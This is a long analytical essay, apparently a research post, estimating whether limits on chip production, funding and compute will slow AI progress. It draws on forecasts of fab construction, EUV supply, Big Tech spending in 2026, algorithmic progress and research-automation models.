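John Coleman, who builds AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, argues that even very capable AI would speed up chip production only a little (*John Coleman's Shortform*; at greater length in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*). If an AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, Coleman expects that advanced chip capacity would grow by 16.8–18.2 percent a year over the next two or three years, compared with the baseline of 14 percent projected by the industry group SEMI. Coleman calls the size of the increase a guess based on experience.

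Part of the argument is that a fab takes 18 to 38 months to build, depending on the country. Coleman thinks better planning would save only three to six months, because concrete needs time to harden and nobody can install machines before the building is ready. This delay doesn't set the growth rate, though, since a company that starts ten fabs at once waits no longer than a company that starts one. Construction time mostly limits output in the first few years, which is the period Coleman's forecast covers.

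The supply of EUV machines is a more serious obstacle. Coleman estimates that each takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and notes that the suppliers of its specialised parts have limits of their own. Even so, 14 percent already looks low as a baseline. ASML plans to make about 85 machines in 2027, which would increase the number in use by about a quarter, and it made that plan without the kind of AI Coleman describes. Coleman says the forecast would change if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, an increase that anyone could check in ASML's accounts.

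Coleman's best argument is that AI could learn more from each run of wafers but would still need those runs to improve yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer goes through thousands of steps that affect each other in ways engineers do not fully understand, so a change at step 50 can cause defects at step 350. A fab has to run real wafers to find out whether it does, and one run can take months. Reaching a good yield on a leading process has historically taken one to two years.

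In *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline*, Negele examines the steps between a finished chip design and mass production on an existing process. Negele finds that companies could probably complete these steps faster if they spent more than makes economic sense today. If AI made each month of delay more expensive, they would have a reason to spend more. The extra spending would help most with new designs and least with new processes, where yield is the main problem.

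Coleman does not think labor is a lasting limit. Entry-level technicians can train in 8 to 10 weeks, full qualification takes about two years, and AI could improve the teaching. Coleman expects little from humanoid robots, because advanced fabs already run automatically apart from maintenance and repairs. That is a good argument about work inside a fab, but it applies less to the companies that build fabs, grind mirrors and assemble machines, where people still do much of the work.

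Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues the opposite for industry as a whole. Binder used 2017 US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. From these, Binder calculated how fast the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and companies reinvested everything they made. Physical output would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included, because the economy could manufacture the workers it needed to staff new factories. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years.

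Binder's calculation leaves chip growth uncertain because its tables record how much chipmakers spend on equipment, but not that only one company, ASML, knows how to make EUV machines. If ASML's suppliers cannot pass on their skills quickly, chip production could grow much more slowly than the average industry. But an AI that matched human experts could help a second company learn to make the machines, and twenty years is a long time to keep a monopoly. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows rapid growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

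The table shows why the disagreement matters. Its figures are again based on a 30 percent yearly improvement per wafer and a steady rise in AI's share of wafers from 12 to 60 percent over twenty years.

| Wafer growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Wafer growth over 20 years | Annual growth in new AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | TSMC's record, 2014–2023 | 4.7-fold | 1.52-fold |
| 14% | Coleman's baseline | 14-fold | 1.61-fold |
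| 18% | Coleman's forecast with advanced AI | 27-fold | 1.66-fold |
| 23% | Rate needed to stay at the slowdown threshold | about 60-fold | 1.73-fold |
| 41% | Output doubling every two years, slower than Binder expects | about 1,000-fold | 1.99-fold |

If Coleman's rates lasted and developers still wanted that much compute, chip supply would eventually grow too slowly to prevent a slowdown. At Binder's rates, supply would grow fast enough to prevent one. Even the lowest rate in the table would let compute grow by 50% a year, so ordinary production limits are a much better reason to expect a slowdown than a halt.

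### Why today's workforce is a poor guide

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The forecasters calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

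The forecast moved this far in three months, so it could move back. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold, and the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario has overestimated the speed of AI progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. AI research is also easier to automate than chip-making because it happens mostly on computers.

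But the forecast could be wrong by ten years and still matter for 2046. If AI could do most of the industry's engineering by 2037, companies would have nine years left, enough to build about two rounds of factories. A limit based on the number of human engineers, such as the one Negele and colleagues found for 2034, might no longer apply, but the physical delays Coleman describes would remain.

AI that arrived this late would probably not prevent an earlier slowdown. If wafer output grew by 14 percent a year for ten years and then doubled every two years, after twenty years it would be about 120 times its starting level, twice what the threshold requires. But three years of slow growth in the first decade would already have been enough for a slowdown if developers had wanted more chips than factories could make. To prevent that, AI would have to help build fabs and EUV machines faster by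 about the early 2030s, when AI companies run out of capacity to take from other buyers.

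## How much compute developers will want and can pay for

Slow growth in chip production limits AI only if developers would buy more chips than factories make. Demand is harder to forecast than supply, partly because the number of chips developers want depends on the price.

At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs about $24,000 a year. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, assumes that replacing one worker at the hardest tasks takes at least 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year before any improvement in software. About 16 H100s could do that much at their theoretical speed, and renting them would cost about $380,000 a year. Few employers would pay that, but many would pay $38,000 if rents fell by 90%. Any forecast of how many chips developers will want in 2040 must therefore specify a price. The most useful price for this question is roughly the lowest at which manufacturers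 would still build new factories. If buyers would take far more chips at that price than factories can make, supply is the limit.

### Three ways to project demand

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that recent growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models at the time of the study. A cluster able to train one would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of American GDP.

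This simple method has recently done better than expert judgment. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). Analysts also keep postponing the year in which they expect spending growth to peak (FactSet, 2026).

Training compute cannot keep growing 4.5-fold a year for twenty years. Epoch AI estimates that a leading training run uses about 2.5 percent of the world's installed AI compute while it is running, and that installed compute grows 2.3-fold a year. At those rates, the share used by one run would nearly double every year and reach 100 percent in five or six years.

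Purchase trends are also a weak guide to demand when chips are scarce, because purchases then reflect how many chips factories made, and buyers could have wanted many more. A forecaster who extends the 2026 trend may be projecting supply rather than demand.

A forecaster can also choose a goal, such as AI that can do every job, and estimate the compute it requires. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, starts from human-level AI and estimates how many wafers it would require. GATE assumes that training an AI able to do all economic tasks would take 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP using the methods of early 2025, with a range of 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>.

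That range is too wide to support much of a conclusion about chips. If better methods eventually cut the requirement 10,000-fold, meeting GATE's central figure would take about five billion H100s running for a year at their theoretical speed. The low figure would take fewer than two million, less than a tenth of the AI compute that existed at the end of 2025, and the high figure about 160 trillion. The estimates rest on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, so better data about the chip industry would not narrow them. Reaching the goal would not end demand either, since companies would then want chips to run the new system.

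**Modeling what investors will fund.** GATE assumes a planner who divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over time. If AI will eventually do most work, the planner should invest enormous sums. Epoch AI reports that the optimal immediate investment in AI in the model is $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of annual world output, but calls this result dubious.

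Real investors do not know what return they will get. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. GATE has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much compute is needed for automation and learns as AI improves, which should make investment more cautious. Even then, the planner counts the benefits to everyone, whereas investors count only their own profit, which may be a small share of those benefits when AI companies compete.

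For the next two or three years, the trend is probably the best guide to demand, because companies have already signed many of the contracts. After that, the main uncertainty is how much investors will fund. Estimates of how much compute a capability needs are most useful for showing that demand in the 2040s could be almost any size.

### What happens when spending stops rising

Growth in compute has two sources:

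growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, estimates that the compute available for the largest training runs has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.4-fold. Spending must therefore have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. A 2,000-fold increase, which takes six years at the earlier rate, would then take more than 22 years, longer than the twenty years this forecast covers.

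The same arithmetic applies to the world's stock of AI compute. Suppose factories add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million, and annual spending then stays flat. If value for money improves 1.4-fold a year, the stock would grow about 4.8-fold in the next three years, just short of the 5.2-fold needed to avoid a slowdown. If 30 percent of chips also wore out or became obsolete every year, the rate used in GATE, the stock would grow only 3.3-fold.

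Money, not chips, would have caused that slowdown, so the funding limit lowers the probability that chips cause one. For example, a forecaster might put that probability at 40 percent if spending keeps rising quickly and 10 percent if it stalls first. If a stall is as likely as not, the total is 25 percent:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Growth in compute might not fall to 1.4-fold a year. Chip designers earn large profits, which should shrink if orders stop growing. If lower margins cut the cost of a training system by 60 percent, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as much compute. This could happen only once, however, and would add less than three years of growth at the 1.4-fold rate. Spending could also keep growing slowly. Nesov considers long-run growth in spending of about 10 percent a year plausible, which would raise growth in compute to about 1.55-fold, still below the slowdown threshold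 of 1.73.

Performance per dollar may also improve by less than 1.4-fold a year. Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if sales stop growing, their products may improve more slowly. Epoch AI's own estimate of past improvement is lower, at 1.3-fold a year.

If AI disappoints, Nesov expects spending to collapse in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower base. This would threaten chip supply more than a plateau would, because a collapse could stop companies from building logic fabs and EUV machines, as the 2023 slump did with memory fabs. Even a forecaster who expects money to run out first should therefore assign some probability to a later slowdown caused by chip supply.

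### Spending and revenue in late 2026

Spending is still rising. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. The first four account for $740 billion of that. At the start of the year they had planned $610 billion, already about 70 percent more than in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*.

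Commitments for later years are larger still. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home, splits the total into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases. Alphabet's commitments passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. The totals include some spending unrelated to AI chips, such as content licences and Meta's consumer devices. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data center leases that have not begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years.

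Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a similar count by Morgan Stanley, in which seven companies, including Nvidia, had about $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments, plus roughly $770 billion in debt and leases on their balance sheets. The two counts overlap, so adding them together would count some amounts twice.

These commitments make demand over the next few years more certain, but they do not show that the companies can afford to keep increasing their spending. Epoch AI compared capital spending at the five companies Bloomberg counted with their operating cash flow, which is the cash their businesses generate before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, spending grew about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.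 For Alphabet, this would happen early in 2027, for Meta in the third quarter of 2027, and for Microsoft in 2028.

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet and Meta were already spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in, as were Amazon and SpaceX. Of the five companies Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, only Microsoft was not. One quarter can be unusual, but money seems to be tightening faster than the trend implied.

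Comparing growth rates gives a rough test of whether money or chips will run short first. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and compute per dollar improves 1.3- to 1.4-fold, the amount of new compute should grow 2.2- to 2.4-fold a year. That is close to the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI measured in chip sales. If spending could grow only as fast as cash flow, at 1.23-fold, new compute would grow 1.6- to 1.7-fold. Most estimates of how fast chip production can grow to 2030 are higher than that, so money would become the limit.

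Companies can borrow to fill the gap, but it widens quickly. If spending and cash flow were both $800 billion a year when they crossed, two more years of growth at 70 percent a year for spending and 23 percent for cash flow would take them to about $2.3 trillion and $1.2 trillion, leaving $1.1 trillion a year to raise elsewhere. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. A gap of $1.1 trillion would equal nearly 30 percent of that market.

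In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England expected outside lenders and investors to supply about half of the money for AI infrastructure. It later warned that financing on this scale leaves the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. On October 30, 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because shareholders were worried about AI spending.

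Whether investors keep paying depends on revenue. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* cites the consulting firm Bain's estimate that the build-out will need $2 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030. Epoch AI found that leading AI developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year. If Anthropic's annualized revenue tripled every year from April's $30 billion, it alone would reach $2.4 trillion by the spring of 2030. If it only doubled every year, it would reach $480 billion, and the industry would need several companies of that size to meet Bain's estimate.

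The cloud companies also depend heavily on a few customers. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the major cloud providers' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders. If either ran short of money, a large part of the demand that manufacturers are building for could disappear within a few months.

Early in 2026, chip supply was a tighter limit than funding. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the time that the company was "supply constrained" even as it expanded. The shortage also brings the funding limit closer, because a cloud company that pays more for memory gets fewer chips for its budget. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung's profit margin reached a record 72 percent and that the company expects the memory shortage to worsen in 2027.

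On this evidence, money is somewhat more likely than chip production to be the main limit by about 2029. The best reason to doubt this is that AI revenue has been tripling each year, and a few more years of that growth would pay for all the chips the factories could make.

### Why longer projects could slow investment

Epoch AI gives a separate reason to expect slower growth, even if AI turns out to be profitable. Investors usually pay for expansion in rounds of perhaps tenfold rather than a thousandfold at once. After each round, they wait until the new systems reach customers and look at the returns before deciding whether to continue. Each round takes longer than the last because larger projects run into slower parts of the supply chain.

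| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chipmaker upgrade a fab | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Have a chipmaker build a new advanced fab | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

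Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. When it made the estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would appear around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, Epoch AI expects it around 2035.

Even with that delay, spending would grow from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, or about 1.5-fold a year. Because chips would also get cheaper, compute would still roughly double each year. That is above the slowdown threshold, though growth would be below average in the later years.

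Events in 2026 count against the timing of this argument. Epoch AI expected investors to wait for evidence, but cloud companies signed leases of up to 30 years and chip buyers reserved factory capacity for 2028. Epoch AI had listed ways the effect could be weaker. Investors might learn to judge returns from tests of a system before its release. Builders can also work faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. A typical project of that size takes one to two years.

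If longer projects do slow growth, the limit is money if investors are holding back until they see results, or chips if they have already placed orders and are waiting for a fab to open. The spending commitments made in 2026 make a chip limit more likely than it was when Epoch AI wrote. They also make a collapse more costly, because companies are promising money years before they know what the compute will earn.

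### What it costs to expand quickly

Money and chips are not entirely separate limits, since buyers can pay manufacturers to build faster. GATE describes the cost of doing so with a formula. Let g be the new compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. With GATE's usual settings, an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years, each unit of compute costs this many times as much as it would if the industry expanded very slowly:

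average cost = ((1 + 2g)<sup>4</sup> − 1) / 8g

The 2 in front of g is the timescale. Epoch AI chose 2 because a study of 635 fab projects found that a fab takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. It chose a high exponent, within a range of 3 to 5, because AI chips need specialised equipment and materials that suppliers cannot quickly make more of.

| New compute as a share of the stock | Average cost per unit | Cost of the last unit |
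|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times | 8 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 27 times |
| 200% | 39 times | 125 times |

At a growth rate of 50 percent a year, GATE's threshold for significant extra costs, compute is already almost four times as expensive. The sixteenfold rise for each doubling of speed applies only at much faster rates than those in the table.

Under the formula, extra money mostly raises prices when the industry is growing fast. If the stock of compute is doubling every year, buyers who double their spending get only about 28 percent more new compute. If the stock is growing 10 percent a year, they get about 66 percent more. In a competitive market, the price would follow the cost of making the last unit, so manufacturers that can produce more cheaply would make very large profits, which is consistent with Samsung's record margin.

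The formula, though, predicts a much larger price increase than the boom has caused so far. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which corresponds to 200 percent in the table, but chips did not become nearly 39 times as expensive. One reason is that AI companies took over existing capacity from other buyers. The formula may fit better once they have used up that capacity.

### When supply and demand cross

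A small example shows how much depends on the difference between two growth rates. Suppose that in 2027, at the prices then current, buyers would take 150 units of new compute while factories can make 100. Demand then grows 1.6-fold a year, which is what a 20 percent annual rise in spending and slightly better than 1.3-fold gains in value for money would give. Supply grows 1.9-fold. After t years:

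demand = 150 × 1.6<sup>t</sup>

supply = 100 × 1.9<sup>t</sup>

They are equal when (1.9 / 1.6)<sup>t</sup> = 1.5, so

t = ln 1.5 / ln(1.9 / 1.6) ≈ 2.4

The shortage ends in 2029, but if demand instead grows 1.8-fold, it lasts until 2034, and if demand grows twofold, it never ends. Nobody can forecast growth in AI spending accurately enough to tell these cases apart, so a forecaster should spread the probability over all three.

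The example holds prices constant, but in practice they would rise during the shortage, which would discourage some buyers and pay for some extra production. The lines also should not continue far beyond the crossing, because manufacturers will not keep building factories for chips that nobody orders. They would slow down until supply grew about as fast as demand, and would then have little spare capacity if demand sped up again.

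Suppose they do this, and in 2032 a lack of EUV machines cuts growth in supply to 1.5-fold a year while demand keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Three years later, buyers would want about 21 percent more new compute than factories could make. If the stock was also growing 1.5-fold a year by then, this would count as a slowdown caused by chips. But with unlimited chips, growth would have been only slightly faster, and still below the threshold. To estimate how much a shortage matters, a forecaster has to compare growth during the shortage with the growth that buyers could otherwise have paid for.

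## How much a chip shortage would slow AI progress

A chip shortage could slow AI progress less than it slows growth in compute, because developers can also improve their methods. How much this offsets the shortage depends on whether researchers can find better methods without more chips for experiments.

### Better methods and more research

Algorithmic progress means getting the same AI performance from less compute. If training a model to a given level of performance takes 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with this year's methods and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> with next year's, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer that also triples its physical compute has nine times as much effective compute.

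*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Other estimates collected in the paper range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the training runs and which methods are counted.

Labs might also replace some chips with research labor, whether human or AI. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company trying to minimize costs changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 chips per researcher and the price of chips doubles relative to researchers' pay. The lab would cut back to about 620 chips per researcher if the elasticity were 0.7, and to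 about 170 if it were 2.58.

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers while the number of chips is fixed eventually achieves almost nothing. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

### If compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how AI would progress if researchers had no substitute for chips. It measures progress by the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

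Their model has two main assumptions. The first is that task length depends on effective compute. The second is that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute used for experiments and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute, then:

yearly gain in A ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more. When E grows at a steady rate, growth in A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experimental compute grow together, it follows that:

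growth in task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

The growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If compute triples every year, these figures imply that task length doubles about every nine months, which is reasonably close to the measured seven months.

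If compute grows at half its earlier logarithmic rate, so does the length of tasks AI can complete. A slowdown, as defined here, requires growth at least that slow. Over three years at exactly that rate, the tasks AI can complete would become about four times as long, instead of 18 times.

To test the first assumption, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the assumption is right, task length should rise with compute at the same rate in both families. They estimated task lengths mostly from scores on other tests. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups they compared (R² = 0.906). Adjusting for models trained on more or less data than is ideal for their size raised this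 to 95 percent.

The fit is good, but it covers only two families and levels off slightly at the top. It also does not test the second assumption, on which the strict link between compute and progress depends. Compute and research staff both grew quickly over the same years as task length, so the historical trend cannot show which input mattered more. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving growth in compute reduces growth in task length by about 45 percent instead of 50.

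In OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, growth in compute slows from about 2028. The model treats slower growth the same whatever its cause, including a chip shortage. Under these projections, it predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because AI reaches that level later, so more of the progress happens at the slower rate. If the returns to compute are diminishing, as the leveling off may indicate, the delays grow, and week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

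### Task lengths measured in 2026

The slowdown in that projection has not begun, so nobody can check the delays yet, but measurements from 2026 already cast doubt on its starting point. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of test tasks from 170 to 228. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks in this set of about 14.5 hours with 50 percent reliability and of about an hour with 80 percent.

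A working month is about 167 hours, or 11.5 times 14.5 hours. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in early 2028, before the projected slowdown could delay them much. It would reach them at 80 percent reliability in about mid-2030, so the slowdown could still cause part of that delay.

Recent growth has been faster than that. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. At tenfold a year, AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2027 and 80 percent reliability in 2028.

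Tenfold growth is a problem for the simple version of the model, because total compute did not speed up nearly as much. The essay attributes the difference to developers rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget. If that is right, compute still drives progress, but how developers use it matters as well as the total.

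The long task lengths are also uncertain, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to the particular dates, but still expect slower growth in compute to slow progress.

### Could AI researchers manage with the chips they have?

The second assumption rules out the possibility some researchers consider most important, which is that AI progress could speed up even without new chips. If AI can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, which then improve the software again.

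The usual objection is that researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments take compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines it with a standard economic formula. Let K be compute and L research labor, both set at 1 today:

research speed = (0.5 × K<sup>ρ</sup> + 0.5 × L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

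The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, even unlimited labor cannot raise research speed above 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>.

| Elasticity | ρ | Speed with 100 times the labor | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 times | about 1,000 times |
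| 1 | 0 | 10 times | no limit |

Skeptics at Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7, estimated for American manufacturing, which would limit research to about six times its present speed. Davidson considers a limit below ten times implausible and expects ρ to lie between −0.2 and 0, partly because the manufacturing estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labor by thousands. More efficient algorithms would also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips.

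A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter for algorithmic progress, and that more efficient algorithms do not allow more of those, because the largest runs benefit from them too. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute for ten years. Labs could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is the best argument for Davidson's view, although the number of researchers was also growing quickly, which may have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

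The limits in the table also depend on the two weights of 0.5, which nobody has measured well. With an elasticity of 0.71, research could go at most 20 times as fast if compute has a weight of 0.3, and at most 2.4 times as fast if it has a weight of 0.7.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted total research compute, which would make chips and researchers easy to substitute for each other, but −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the largest models. A negative value is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments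 at all.

The study had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. It also assumed, for lack of data, that every company's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used far more compute than its final training runs. The two results are therefore much weaker evidence for either number than for the claim that the definition of an experiment matters.

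Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know the elasticity. They ask how much more productive research must become with each point on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities for progress to keep speeding up without more compute or staff. They calculate about 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI, over a period in which its models improved by 16 points:

4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

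This is a gain of 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising. On their figures, software progress could not sustain itself over that period, but it may be able to before a chip slowdown in the 2030s.

In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI would raise effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware, which is about five years of progress at recent rates. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Some newer work leaves open whether a compute shortage would slow progress. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*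 (2026) models when AI labor can replace human labor but explicitly sets aside shortages of compute for training and experiments.

### How well AI chooses experiments

If labs have too few chips, they gain most from researchers who waste fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly by giving AI models eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The study recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

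A model has a compute multiplier of 2 if it needs 10 hours of chip time to match a result that took an expert 20 hours of chip time. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In a three-year slowdown at the threshold, labs would have about a fifth of the experimental compute that the earlier trend would have given them. If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to full-scale research, that compute would be as useful as almost half of the trend amount. If AI started at human level and improved at the recent rate, it would make up the whole shortfall in about seven months. Progress would not need to fall below today's pace, but it would still be slower than without a shortage, when labs would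 have the same AI researchers and more compute.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over so neatly. The multiplier measures how quickly a model matches a given result, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

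The models also did not come up with new ideas. An AI reviewer sorted 540 of their submissions by originality and found no components missing from the existing literature, either in those submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments. The human experts produced none under the same limits, so the tasks may not have required new ideas. But in a long shortage, researchers would use up the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

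Testing how well AI decides what to study is harder, partly because researchers disagree about what is worth studying. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 percent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The agents matched the broad directions of human research but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

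Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, whose parameters had previously come from expert judgment. This moved the median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments. Even so, the evidence from 2026 makes it harder than it was a year earlier to defend the assumption that only compute matters.

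### What Chinese labs show

Chinese developers have far less compute than the leading American ones, yet their best models trail by months. This is the closest thing to a real experiment on the effects of a chip shortage, so the lag is worth comparing with the one that Whitfill and colleagues' model would predict.

Suppose a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute, an invented figure, and both triple their compute every year. The lab reaches the leader's current level of compute after

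ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

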